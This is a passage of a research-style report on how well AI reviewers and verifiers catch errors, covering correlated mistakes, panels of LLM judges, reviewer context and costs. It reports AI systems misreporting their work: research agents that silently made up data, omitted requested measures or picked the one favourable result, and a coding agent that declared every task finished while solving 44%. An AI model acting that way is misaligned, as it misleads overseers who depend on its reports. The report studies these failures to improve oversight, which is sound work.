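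A verifier that merely writes another fluent solution can also overturn a correct answer, as *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out. The paper recommends recording whether the verifier found a concrete inconsistency, such as an arithmetic mismatch, and whether the final answer changed. A developer could then see how often answers changed without the verifier finding an inconsistency.

A reviewer fails most seriously when it repeats the original mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers had it solve the problem again in a fresh session without seeing its first answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original mistake or was compatible with it.

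Agreement of this kind says little about whether an answer is right. Suppose that a generator is right 80% of the time, and that a reviewer who solves the problem again agrees with 95% of its right answers and 79% of its wrong ones. When the two agree, the chance that the answer is right is:

```
(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.79) ≈ 0.83
```

The second solution raised confidence by only three percentage points. If the reviewer had agreed with just 5% of the wrong answers, confidence would be nearly 99%. The value of re-derivation depends on how often the author and reviewer make the same mistake, which may still happen when the reviewer starts in a fresh session.

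In these experiments, reviewers caught fewer wrong answers when the proposed answer was hidden. Averaged over five sets of questions, reviewers who saw the proposed answer accepted 73% of wrong answers, while those who solved the problem again before comparing accepted 90%. Small models reading medical images are an unfavourable case for re-derivation, because a model that misreads an image once will often misread it again. The result may not carry over to stronger models or to tasks with written evidence, but it shows that re-derivation is not always the stricter check.

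Jin and colleagues had more success when they used the second answer to decide what to look for. Their method rechecks answers that an ordinary review has accepted, in three steps:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, and turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side it is on.
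2. A fresh session sees only the image and that question, and records what it observes.
3. The model sees both answers in random order and decides which one the recorded observation supports. The original answer stands only if the observation supports it.

Asking the models a narrow question about the point in dispute lowered the share of wrong answers they accepted to 39.5%. They also rejected more right answers, so a fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Balanced accuracy was 61% with the narrow question, 56% with ordinary review and about 53% when the models solved the whole problem again. Guessing would give 50%, so the models still judged poorly.

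## Errors that author and reviewer share even in separate contexts

A fresh session of the same model lacks the author's conversation, but it has the same training and usually works from the same request and files. Any of these three may have caused the author's mistake. A *shared blind spot* is an error that author and reviewer both miss for the same reason. It differs from Tsui's self-correction blind spot, which concerns errors that a model can correct when they come from a user.

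Training is the hardest of these causes to remove. Python can also number the days of the week from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, in which case `>= 6` correctly tests for the weekend. A model that has seen this correct version many times in training might write the Saturday bug in one session and miss it when reviewing the code in another.

An ambiguous request can have the same effect. "Ten business days from the invoice" doesn't settle whether the invoice date counts as the first day, and a model that always reads it one way will miss the other reading when it reviews. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 language models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points and the other two gave 6 to 8. Twenty-two of the models gave marks close to the higher ones, three fell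 in between, and one came close to the lower marks. Three examiners are too few to show how people in general would divide, but a panel of these models would have given little sign that a qualified examiner disagreed.

Author and reviewer may also trust the same misleading file. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three attempts to report a company's 2025 revenue. Two take 100 million from a draft and one takes 120 million from the final report. Comparing the attempts reveals that the amounts conflict, but it cannot reveal that all three are in dollars when they should be in euros.

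Zhang and colleagues also measured how often this kind of agreement is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted professional tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

### Why like reviewers fail together

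Engineers met this problem long before language models, in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the programs' failures tend to coincide even if the teams never communicate.

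Their argument carries over to reviewers. Let t be the probability that a reviewer of a given kind misses a particular error. Some errors are harder to spot than others, so t varies. Two such reviewers who work separately both miss the error with probability t × t, and the average over all errors is:

```
E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)
```

The first term is the usual estimate for independent misses. The second is the variance of t, which is zero only if every error is equally hard to find. Otherwise the usual estimate is too low.

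Suppose a set of files contains 100 errors. A reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each of the 80 easy ones and an 80% chance of missing each of the 20 hard ones. On average, one reviewer misses 8 easy errors and 16 hard ones, or 24 in total. If two reviewers' misses were independent across the whole set, both would miss 24% of 24% of the errors, or about 5.8. In this example, both miss an average of 80 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.8² = 13.6. Two thirds of the errors the first reviewer misses are hard, so the second reviewer misses 57% of them, compared with 24% of the full set.

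A majority vote can need many more programs when their failures are correlated than when they are independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Getting the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes five programs if failures are independent, and seventeen in their model.

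### A weaker reviewer can be the better second one

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. For two unlike reviewers with miss probabilities t₁ and t₂, a covariance replaces the variance:

```
E[t₁ · t₂] = E[t₁] · E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂)
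```

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when one reviewer tends to catch the errors that the other tends to miss, and the pair then catches more errors than independence predicts. The table pairs the reviewer from the example with three possible partners.

| Second reviewer | Misses easy / hard errors | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
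| Same kind as the first | 10% / 80% | 24 | 5.8 | 13.6 |
| Weaker, with different strengths | 40% / 20% | 36 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Weaker, with the same weakness | 20% / 90% | 34 | 8.2 | 16.0 |

The reviewer that scores worst on its own is the best one to pair with the first reviewer. It catches most of the hard errors, and the first reviewer catches most of the easy ones it misses. The last row shows that a weaker or different reviewer doesn't necessarily help, since that one has trouble with the same errors as the first. Developers therefore can't choose a second reviewer by overall score. It is more useful to test each candidate on the errors the first reviewer missed and to count its false alarms.

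If nobody has run such a test, mixing two kinds of reviewer is still fairly safe. In this model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a mixed pair can't jointly miss more errors than the worse of the two same-kind pairs. But the two reviewers might become more alike if a developer keeps tuning both on the same past errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

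### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test with human programmers. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests.

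Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates imply only about 130 such cases if failures are independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

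About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works with exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. Some programmers checked only one of the two possible angles when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Students from different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults came from the specification.

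This is close to re-derivation by isolated reviewers, and the isolation didn't prevent the overlap. Some of the overlap might come from testing, which may remove the unusual faults and leave the subtle ones that many people make. The experiment also covers only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that separate versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the research and finds clear evidence that diversity brings some gain in reliability, but no agreement about how much.

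### How often language models make the same mistake

Two programs that fail on the same test may still give different wrong answers, which would alert anyone who compared the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. They compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

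| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by 6.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on Helm. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13 points higher on Helm. So two excellent models from rival companies may agree on errors more than two mediocre ones do.

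The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the result. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, they count as making the same mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Some of the measured overlap may therefore reflect the questions more than the models.

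Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy:

```
κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they agree on 78% instead, κ is about 0.37. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with capability. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains the trend.

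The overlap also affects judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked 67% as correct for Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

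The models in both studies are now old, but newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority vote missed some correct answers that individual models had given.

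A common way to express the overlap is the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product descriptions for online shops, calculates it from the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors:

```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)
```

With 21 judge configurations and a correlation ρ of 0.36, the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than three. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* likewise reports little gain from adding judges beyond the fifth. Its judges classified how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and some of their overlap may come from sentences that people also find ambiguous.

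### The floor under any number of reviewers

In the earlier example with 100 errors, adding reviewers of the same kind continues to help, but slowly. It helps less if this kind of reviewer never catches five of the hard errors. The table shows how many errors every reviewer misses. In the last column, the other 15 hard errors are slightly easier to catch than before, to keep the number that one reviewer misses at 24.

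| Reviewers | If misses were independent | Easy and hard errors | Five errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 2.1 | 5.7 |

The last column can never fall below five. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general formula for a system that releases an answer only if every check accepts it. Let p be the share of answers that are right before any check, and b the share of wrong answers that no check of this kind ever catches. If the checks never reject a right answer, the share of released answers that are right can't exceed:

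```
p / (p + (1 − p) · b)
```

If a generator is right 80% of the time and one in ten of its errors falls in the blind spot it shares with its reviewers, extra checks cannot raise the proportion of accepted answers that are correct above 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 97.6%.

Real checks also reject some right answers, and Han shows that adding checks can then make the released answers worse. The early checks remove the errors that are easy to catch. The remaining errors pass almost every later check, while each of those checks still rejects some right answers, so the share of released answers that are right can fall. This can happen even if a single check accepts right answers far more often than wrong ones.

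Majority voting has a higher floor on missed errors than a rule under which one objection is enough. In the example, a single reviewer has an 80% chance of missing each hard error, and a majority vote of three has a 90% chance, because a reviewer who sees the error is usually outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee describe the same effect for programs, including an example in which seven versions fail less often than any larger number. Song's rule of keeping only findings that two of three reviewers share therefore discards the errors that only one reviewer catches.

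Han tested his theory only on simulated data. Running a reviewer twice on each known error is enough to estimate how strongly its misses are correlated, but the floor is hard to measure in practice. If ten reviews in a row miss an error, further reviews might always miss it, or each review might have a 95% chance of missing it, in which case ten misses in a row would happen about 60% of the time. Han also points out that the test has to use the generator's own errors. A reviewer can be excellent at finding planted errors, such as those in Song's files, and still miss the mistakes the generator tends to make.

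Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, is more optimistic. In his model, people and language models criticise one another's statements, and true statements come to dominate if each false one has even a small chance of review by others. But this condition must hold for every false statement, and a false claim that every member of the network believes has no chance of detection, however many members there are.

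### Changing the model, the evidence or the method

Using a different model is the easiest remedy to try and the one researchers have measured most often. In the *SynthAVE* panel, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, this raises the maximum value of a panel from about 1.9 independent votes to 2.9. Switching to a new family therefore helped more than giving the same model a new prompt, but most of the correlation remained.

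Using a reviewer from a different model family also reduces favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four open families choose between pairs of answers. A common measure of favouritism depended almost entirely on which family gave better answers. After correcting for this, the researchers found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Answer order was a larger problem, as the judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

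None of these figures measures how many of a generator's mistakes a second model would catch after the first had missed them. Sion and April's comparison doesn't measure this either. In it, a verifier from another provider detected fewer faults than one from the generator's own provider. The closest evidence that a weaker model can contribute something comes from training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models gained more when their mistakes were less similar to those of the smaller models, and they sometimes learned to answer questions that they still got wrong when trained on the correct labels instead.

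A second model doesn't help if it reads the same faulty file as the first. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about agents that vote on an action while relying on the same search index or monitoring data. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof by Bara that someone who sees only the reviewers' reports can't tell independent confirmation from several copies of one source's claim. Reviewers should therefore say where each finding came from. An experiment has to vary the model and the source separately to show whether changing one matters more than changing the other, as the commit-gate benchmark does.

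Zhang and colleagues measured what a reviewer gains from evidence and tools when the model stays the same. Their system starts with ten attempts at a task. One session uses the source files to check the points on which the attempts disagree. Another looks for evidence against the points on which they all agree, and for requirements that every attempt missed. A third session, which does not see the history of the other two, weighs the findings, chooses the best attempt and plans corrections.

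Across five collections of office and programming tasks, this raised the average score above that of a single attempt by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing an attempt without correcting it gained 4.4 and 4.1 points. Majority voting and asking a judge to pick the best attempt gained much less. A reviewer with the same access to files and tools but no further guidance achieved only about half of the gain from choosing. The guidance included a human-written list of ways such work goes wrong, such as a growth rate that covers different years from its label. The model could evidently find many of its shared errors once it had guidance on where to look. However, the gain takes a lot of computing, and the scores don't measure how many shared errors remained.

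Human experts have different training from models and can ask the client what he meant, which checking the files can't replace. But their errors aren't independent of one another, as Knight and Leveson showed with programmers, and they may share some misconceptions with models that learned from human writing. In the Thai exam study, examiners and models gave similar marks to the uncontested answers, and the right marks for the contested ones were in dispute, so the study can't show whether people catch errors that models miss. None of these studies measured this directly by giving experts errors that several models had missed and counting how many they caught. The case for using human experts to find errors that models share is therefore still mostly an inference from the experts' different training and access to information.

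## Problems that only context reveals, and what isolation costs

Some defects leave no trace in the finished work, so even the most capable reviewer will miss them if it sees only that work. The table lists six kinds, with examples from a project that contains the business-day function.

| Problem | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Breached instruction | The client asked for no new software libraries, and the code imports one | The client's messages |
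| Omitted requirement | The client wanted public holidays skipped, and the function ignores them | The original request |
| Result chosen from unreported attempts | A report gives the fastest of twenty speed tests as the typical speed | A log of every run |
| Altered test | A test that failed on Saturdays now expects the wrong date | The earlier version of the test |
| Claim about something never run | A note says that all 40 tests pass, but nobody ran them | A record of the commands that were executed |
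| Conflict with other code | The payroll module treats Saturday as a working day, and the new function doesn't | The rest of the code base |

A reviewer doesn't need the generator's explanation of its own work to find any of the six problems, so a developer can hide that explanation and still give the reviewer what it needs.

The last kind is fairly common. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) with human review comments and sorted them by where the evidence for a problem lay. In 66% of them, the changed lines were enough to show the problem. In 21%, a reviewer had to understand the surrounding code in the same file, and in 12% the evidence was in other files that depended on the changed ones. These shares are rough because the sorting relied on which lines the comments referred to. They also cover only problems that a human noticed, so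 they probably leave out most invented test runs.

### Auditing research with and without the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that plan experiments, run them and write the resulting paper. The researchers invented a classification task about sequences of coloured shapes, so it couldn't have been in the systems' training data.

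Several of the problems in the table occurred in runs of two AI systems. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the two performance measures the user had specified. Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data in one run and made up its own data in another, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned this.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to report. They offered each system five candidate experiments and reversed the test results, so the candidate that did worst in training and validation did best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. It never chose that candidate when all the results agreed. Someone who reads only the paper sees one good result and cannot know about the other four.

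The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit papers for four kinds of problem, using 100 papers with each problem and 100 without it. The auditor always had the task description and a set of rules for spotting the problem. In one condition it read only the paper, and in the other it also had the code and logs.

| Problem | Found, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
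|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting of results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged faulty papers hardly more often than sound ones. Access to the logs and code raised d′, which measures how well a judge tells good work from bad, from about 0.07 to 1.3. The improvement was clearest for selective reporting, where detection doubled while false alarms barely changed.

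This is strong evidence that an audit of the paper alone misses a lot, but the size of the gain from adding logs and code may differ in real audits. For two of the four problems, the researchers planted errors by hand, and for the leaked test data they edited the logs to match, which may have made the errors easier to find than real ones. The auditor also knew which problem to look for. Because the auditor received the logs and code together, the results don't separate their contributions. The four problems don't include altered tests or invented runs, so it is still an inference that logs help catch those.

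False alarms would also matter more in practice, because faulty papers would be rarer than in the experiment, where they made up half of the total. If one in ten papers had a given problem, an auditor with the logs would flag 78 of every 100 faulty papers and 270 of every 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

### When more code makes a review worse

Kumar's main experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3, reviewed 100 of the pull requests with three amounts of context. The smallest prompt contained the changed lines and a short summary, the second added related code, and the third also added outlines of the tests. The score rewards finding the issues that human reviewers had raised and deducts points for invented claims, among other things.

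All eight models scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the smallest. The average score fell from 0.147 to 0.110 when the prompt included related code, and to 0.105 when it also included the test outlines. Kumar describes the decline as continuous for every model, but both Mistral models improved slightly with the test outlines. Scores fell even on problems that depended on the surrounding code. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when it received related code.

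Length is an unlikely explanation, since the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. Kumar thinks the models couldn't keep their attention on the changed lines. But only 40% of the fullest prompt, or about 1,000 tokens, was meant for the changes, and half of the pull requests in the collection added at least 158 lines. The extra material may have pushed out some of the code under review. The models also couldn't open a file or run a test, so they depended on what the prompt-building program included.

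*AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem with automatic searches for relevant code. In the error cases it examines, the search often returned code unrelated to the issue, and the reviewer then reliably caught only what the changed lines showed, such as spelling mistakes. The paper's remedy is to let the reviewer look up what it needs during the review.

Other benchmarks can't show how much context helps, because they leave out the problems that require it. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) drops every human comment that a reviewer couldn't have made from the change and its immediate surroundings. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced known bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and had a model discard the bugs it couldn't infer from the code change.

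Even among the remaining bugs, the best reviewing systems found only about a third. When Pereira and colleagues had each model criticise and revise its own review, detection rose by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model and the judge. A reviewer can therefore miss a bug because it lacks the evidence or because it hasn't examined the evidence closely enough, and more context helps only with the first problem.

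### Evidence and advocacy

It matters what kind of context a reviewer gets. A log of executed commands depends on what happened, while the generator's assurances may not. The difference comes down to a ratio:

```
weight = P(text | work is sound) / P(text | work is faulty)
```

If the generator's output always includes a claim that the work is correct, that claim has a weight of 1 and should not change the reviewer's opinion. Suppose a Saturday test passes 99% of the time when the function is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. A pass then has a weight of about 20, which should raise a reviewer's confidence that the function is right from 50% to about 95%.

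Jarmak reports a real case of the first kind, from a comparison of four models on 50 coding tasks. One model submitted its work as finished in every trial, so submission gave no indication of success, and an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them. She recommends never marking a task complete on the agent's report alone, and recording with each test verdict the version of the work, the version of the test and the environment in which it ran. Without those details, a genuine pass for an earlier draft could be mistaken for a pass for the current one.

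Many records fall between evidence and advocacy. A generator's tests may really have passed, but the generator chose what to test. A log is weaker evidence if the agent could edit it, and a summary of the log is advocacy if the generator wrote it. Even source documents can mislead when the generator picked the passages.

The experiments fit this distinction but don't test it directly. Luo and colleagues' auditor was much better at telling sound papers from faulty ones when it had logs and code. Plain justifications mostly made Cai and colleagues' judges more lenient, and false assurances led Liu and Gao's reviewer to overlook missing checks. But advocacy can also be informative, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a weak model's answers more accurately overall when it could read the reasoning. Kumar's results show that even real project code can hurt a review if it is supplied in a poor form.

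The research logs also contained the systems' responses at each stage, so they mixed evidence with advocacy. An experiment could separate the two with four groups of reviewers: one with the artifact alone, one with raw logs, one with the author's account, and one with both. If evidence and advocacy do have different effects, the logs should help reviewers tell sound work from flawed work, while the account should make them more lenient with little or no improvement in their judgment. Neutral text added to the shorter prompts would keep all the prompts the same length.

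### The same model with a narrower task

Zhang and colleagues built VeriHarness to check ten attempts at a task. It shows how much a verifier can gain from better evidence when it is the same model as the generator. The verifier is separate from the sessions that did the work, but it isn't isolated from what happened in them, because it can inspect the attempts' logs as well as their results.

Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage to four things:

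- Several attempts make alternatives visible. When their answers conflict, the verifier has a specific question to investigate that no single attempt faced.
- The work is already finished, so the verifier can concentrate on testing particular claims.
- A targeted search can find evidence that every attempt overlooked. The generator had the same tools but no reason to use them on that claim.
- Written checks, by people or learned from earlier failures, suggest where to look. These can prompt the verifier to notice a requirement that all ten attempts left out.

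They then removed parts of the system in turn. The scores are averages over five collections of office and programming tasks, measured after the verifier had corrected the chosen attempt.

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no verifier | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Checks only points of disagreement | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Checks only points of agreement | 50.0 | 52.6 |
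| No written checks | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Full system | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Investigating agreement and disagreement in separate contexts accounted for only 0.8 points of the full system's gain with either model, while the written checks accounted for more than 2. This suggests that, once the verifier is outside the original session, knowing what to check helps more than further isolation. The comparison doesn't measure the value of a fresh session, because it tests only the separation of the two investigators from each other, not from the generator.

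The system also shows how a narrow task can fail. In one collection, Zhang and colleagues examined the errors that all ten attempts shared and the verifier upheld. In about 70% of these cases, the verifier had correctly confirmed an intermediate result but missed the error in a later step. In the business-day example, a verifier might confirm that 7 November is a Saturday without checking whether the function counts it. Two of the sets of checks that the system learned from its failures now include a warning against treating a matching recalculation as confirmation.

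### Computing costs and delay

Choosing among the ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude. Choosing an attempt and then correcting it cost about three times as much. These prices depend on a discount for text the model has already processed. Without it, choosing would cost $5.40 with Gemini and $13.06 with Claude.

They also exclude the attempts themselves. Zhang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, an average of roughly $4 each across the two models, so ten attempts at a task cost about $40. A developer who already generates several attempts can add this kind of verifier fairly cheaply, but one who normally makes a single attempt would have to pay for nine more.

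The user also has to wait for the investigation, although the two investigators can work at the same time. A few minutes may not matter for a report that took hours. But if other agents start building on the business-day function before its review is finished, a late finding means correcting their work too.

### The work of checking findings

For many teams, the greatest cost will be the time people spend on false alarms. In Song's first experiment, a fresh session reported about 4.5 problems per artifact, of which about 1.4 were planted errors. Suppose that a developer needs ten minutes to check each one:

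```
(4.5 × 10 minutes) / 1.4 ≈ 32 minutes per real error
```

The time spent per real error is the time needed to check one finding divided by the reviewer's precision. Half an hour is well worth spending to catch an error that would send payments out on the wrong day, but it is a long time to spend on an unclear sentence in a tutorial.

Further reviews can take much more work for each new error they find. In Song's follow-up, a second round with questions and answers produced about nine false alarms for each new error it found. Excluding repeated findings, that comes to about 100 minutes per new error.

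Song's artifacts were also unusually faulty, with five planted errors each. Suppose a better artifact contains one error, and the reviewer still has a 27% chance of finding it and raises 3.1 false alarms. It would then report 3.37 problems on average, and the developer would spend about 125 minutes per real error found. The same reviewer therefore becomes less worthwhile as the generator improves, unless it also raises fewer false alarms.

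Isolation can also make each finding slower to check. If the reviewer flags the treatment of Saturdays, someone may have to search a long conversation for the client's remark before dismissing the finding. An incorrect claim about the code itself may take only one test to refute.

A reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs. They counted sound suggestions about style and performance as useful. A team that tracked only whether developers liked the comments would overlook how many bugs the reviewer missed.

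### Findings that nobody acts on

A correct finding is useful only if it changes the work. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct findings left the work unchanged on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. They compared a pipeline with a group discussion, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in every role. In the pipeline, a planner divides up the problem, a solver answers it, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back. In the group discussion, three copies of the model work on a shared answer, and all three must approve it before submission.

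| Outcome | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful criticism that led to a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers left alone after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer, but the group solved more problems because its generator was more responsive to criticism. Assuming every accurate warning is useful, 100 warnings in the pipeline include 86 accurate ones, which lead to about 4 repairs, and its false alarms cause it to revise about 1 correct answer. In the group, 100 warnings include 64 accurate ones, which lead to about 18 repairs, but it also revises about 10 correct answers. Making a generator more responsive therefore helps only if the criticism is good enough or someone checks the revisions.

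The comparison is weak evidence about isolation itself, because the arrangements also differ in their rules. In the group, a single objection can block an answer, while the pipeline's solver can more easily keep its earlier answer. When Yang and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the comparison with Google's Gemma 3, useful criticism again changed far fewer answers in the pipeline than in the group (9% against 74%). The overall ranking of the methods changed, however, so acting on criticism is evidently only part of what makes a system accurate.

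Requiring the pipeline's solver to acknowledge each criticism reduced the share of useful criticism that changed its answer from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems it solved from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could apparently comply by mentioning the criticism and then keeping its answer.

Putting the reviewer's advice directly into the solver's working context raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that presenting advice more directly helps a solver follow it. But useful criticism changed the answer only 22.7% of the time, more often than with forced acknowledgment but less often than in the original pipeline. Better uptake of advice therefore can't explain why this version solved more problems than the original.

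An isolated reviewer's findings may be especially easy to dismiss, because the generator has context that the reviewer lacks. Sometimes the generator is right to dismiss them, as when the client did ask for Saturdays to count. A developer can ask the generator to cite evidence, such as the client's message, whenever it rejects a finding, instead of just stating that the code is correct.

### When another reviewer is worth adding

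An additional isolated reviewer pays for itself if:

```
m · u · V  >  R + D + N · c + H
```

The left side is the benefit, where m is the number of real errors the reviewer finds that existing checks would miss, u is the share of those that someone then fixes correctly, and V is the average value of a fix. The right side adds up the cost of running the reviewer (R), the cost of the delay (D), the cost of checking N findings at c each, and the expected harm from wrong changes made because of false alarms (H).

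This example uses the figures from Song's experiment and assumes that a developer's time costs $60 an hour, so each ten-minute check costs $10. Checking 4.5 findings costs $45. If running the reviewer costs $2 and the delay and harm are negligible, the total is $47. The table shows how valuable an average fix must be to cover that total.

| Assumption | Real errors newly fixed | Break-even value per fix |
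|---|---|---|
| All 1.4 errors are new, and all get fixed | 1.4 | $34 |
| Existing checks would have found half of them | 0.7 | $67 |
| In addition, only half of the new ones get fixed | 0.35 | $134 |

In this example, the cost of running the model hardly matters. Tripling it to $6 would raise the break-even value in the first row by only about $3.

Filtering the findings before a person sees them could save much more time. After the isolated reviewer has recorded its judgment, another session could compare each finding with the client's messages and the execution logs. If this removed two of the 3.1 false alarms and kept every real error, the developer would check 2.5 findings and spend about 18 minutes per real error instead of 32. If it also wrongly discarded 0.4 of the 1.4 real errors, the time per real error would still fall to 21 minutes, but the team would lose more than a quarter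 of the real errors the reviewer had found. For code that handles payments, it might be better to have a person check every finding.

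## Blind and staged review among human experts

In professions that rely on second opinions, it is an established idea to have one reviewer record findings before anyone compares them with the context. Fingerprint examiners, radiologists and financial auditors have all had to decide how much a second reviewer should know, and researchers have measured some of the effects of those decisions.

### Fingerprint comparison

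In March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators connected with the Madrid train bombings. An FBI database search returned 20 possible matches, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed. The Spanish police disagreed in April, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert also confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to another man, Ouhnane Daoud.

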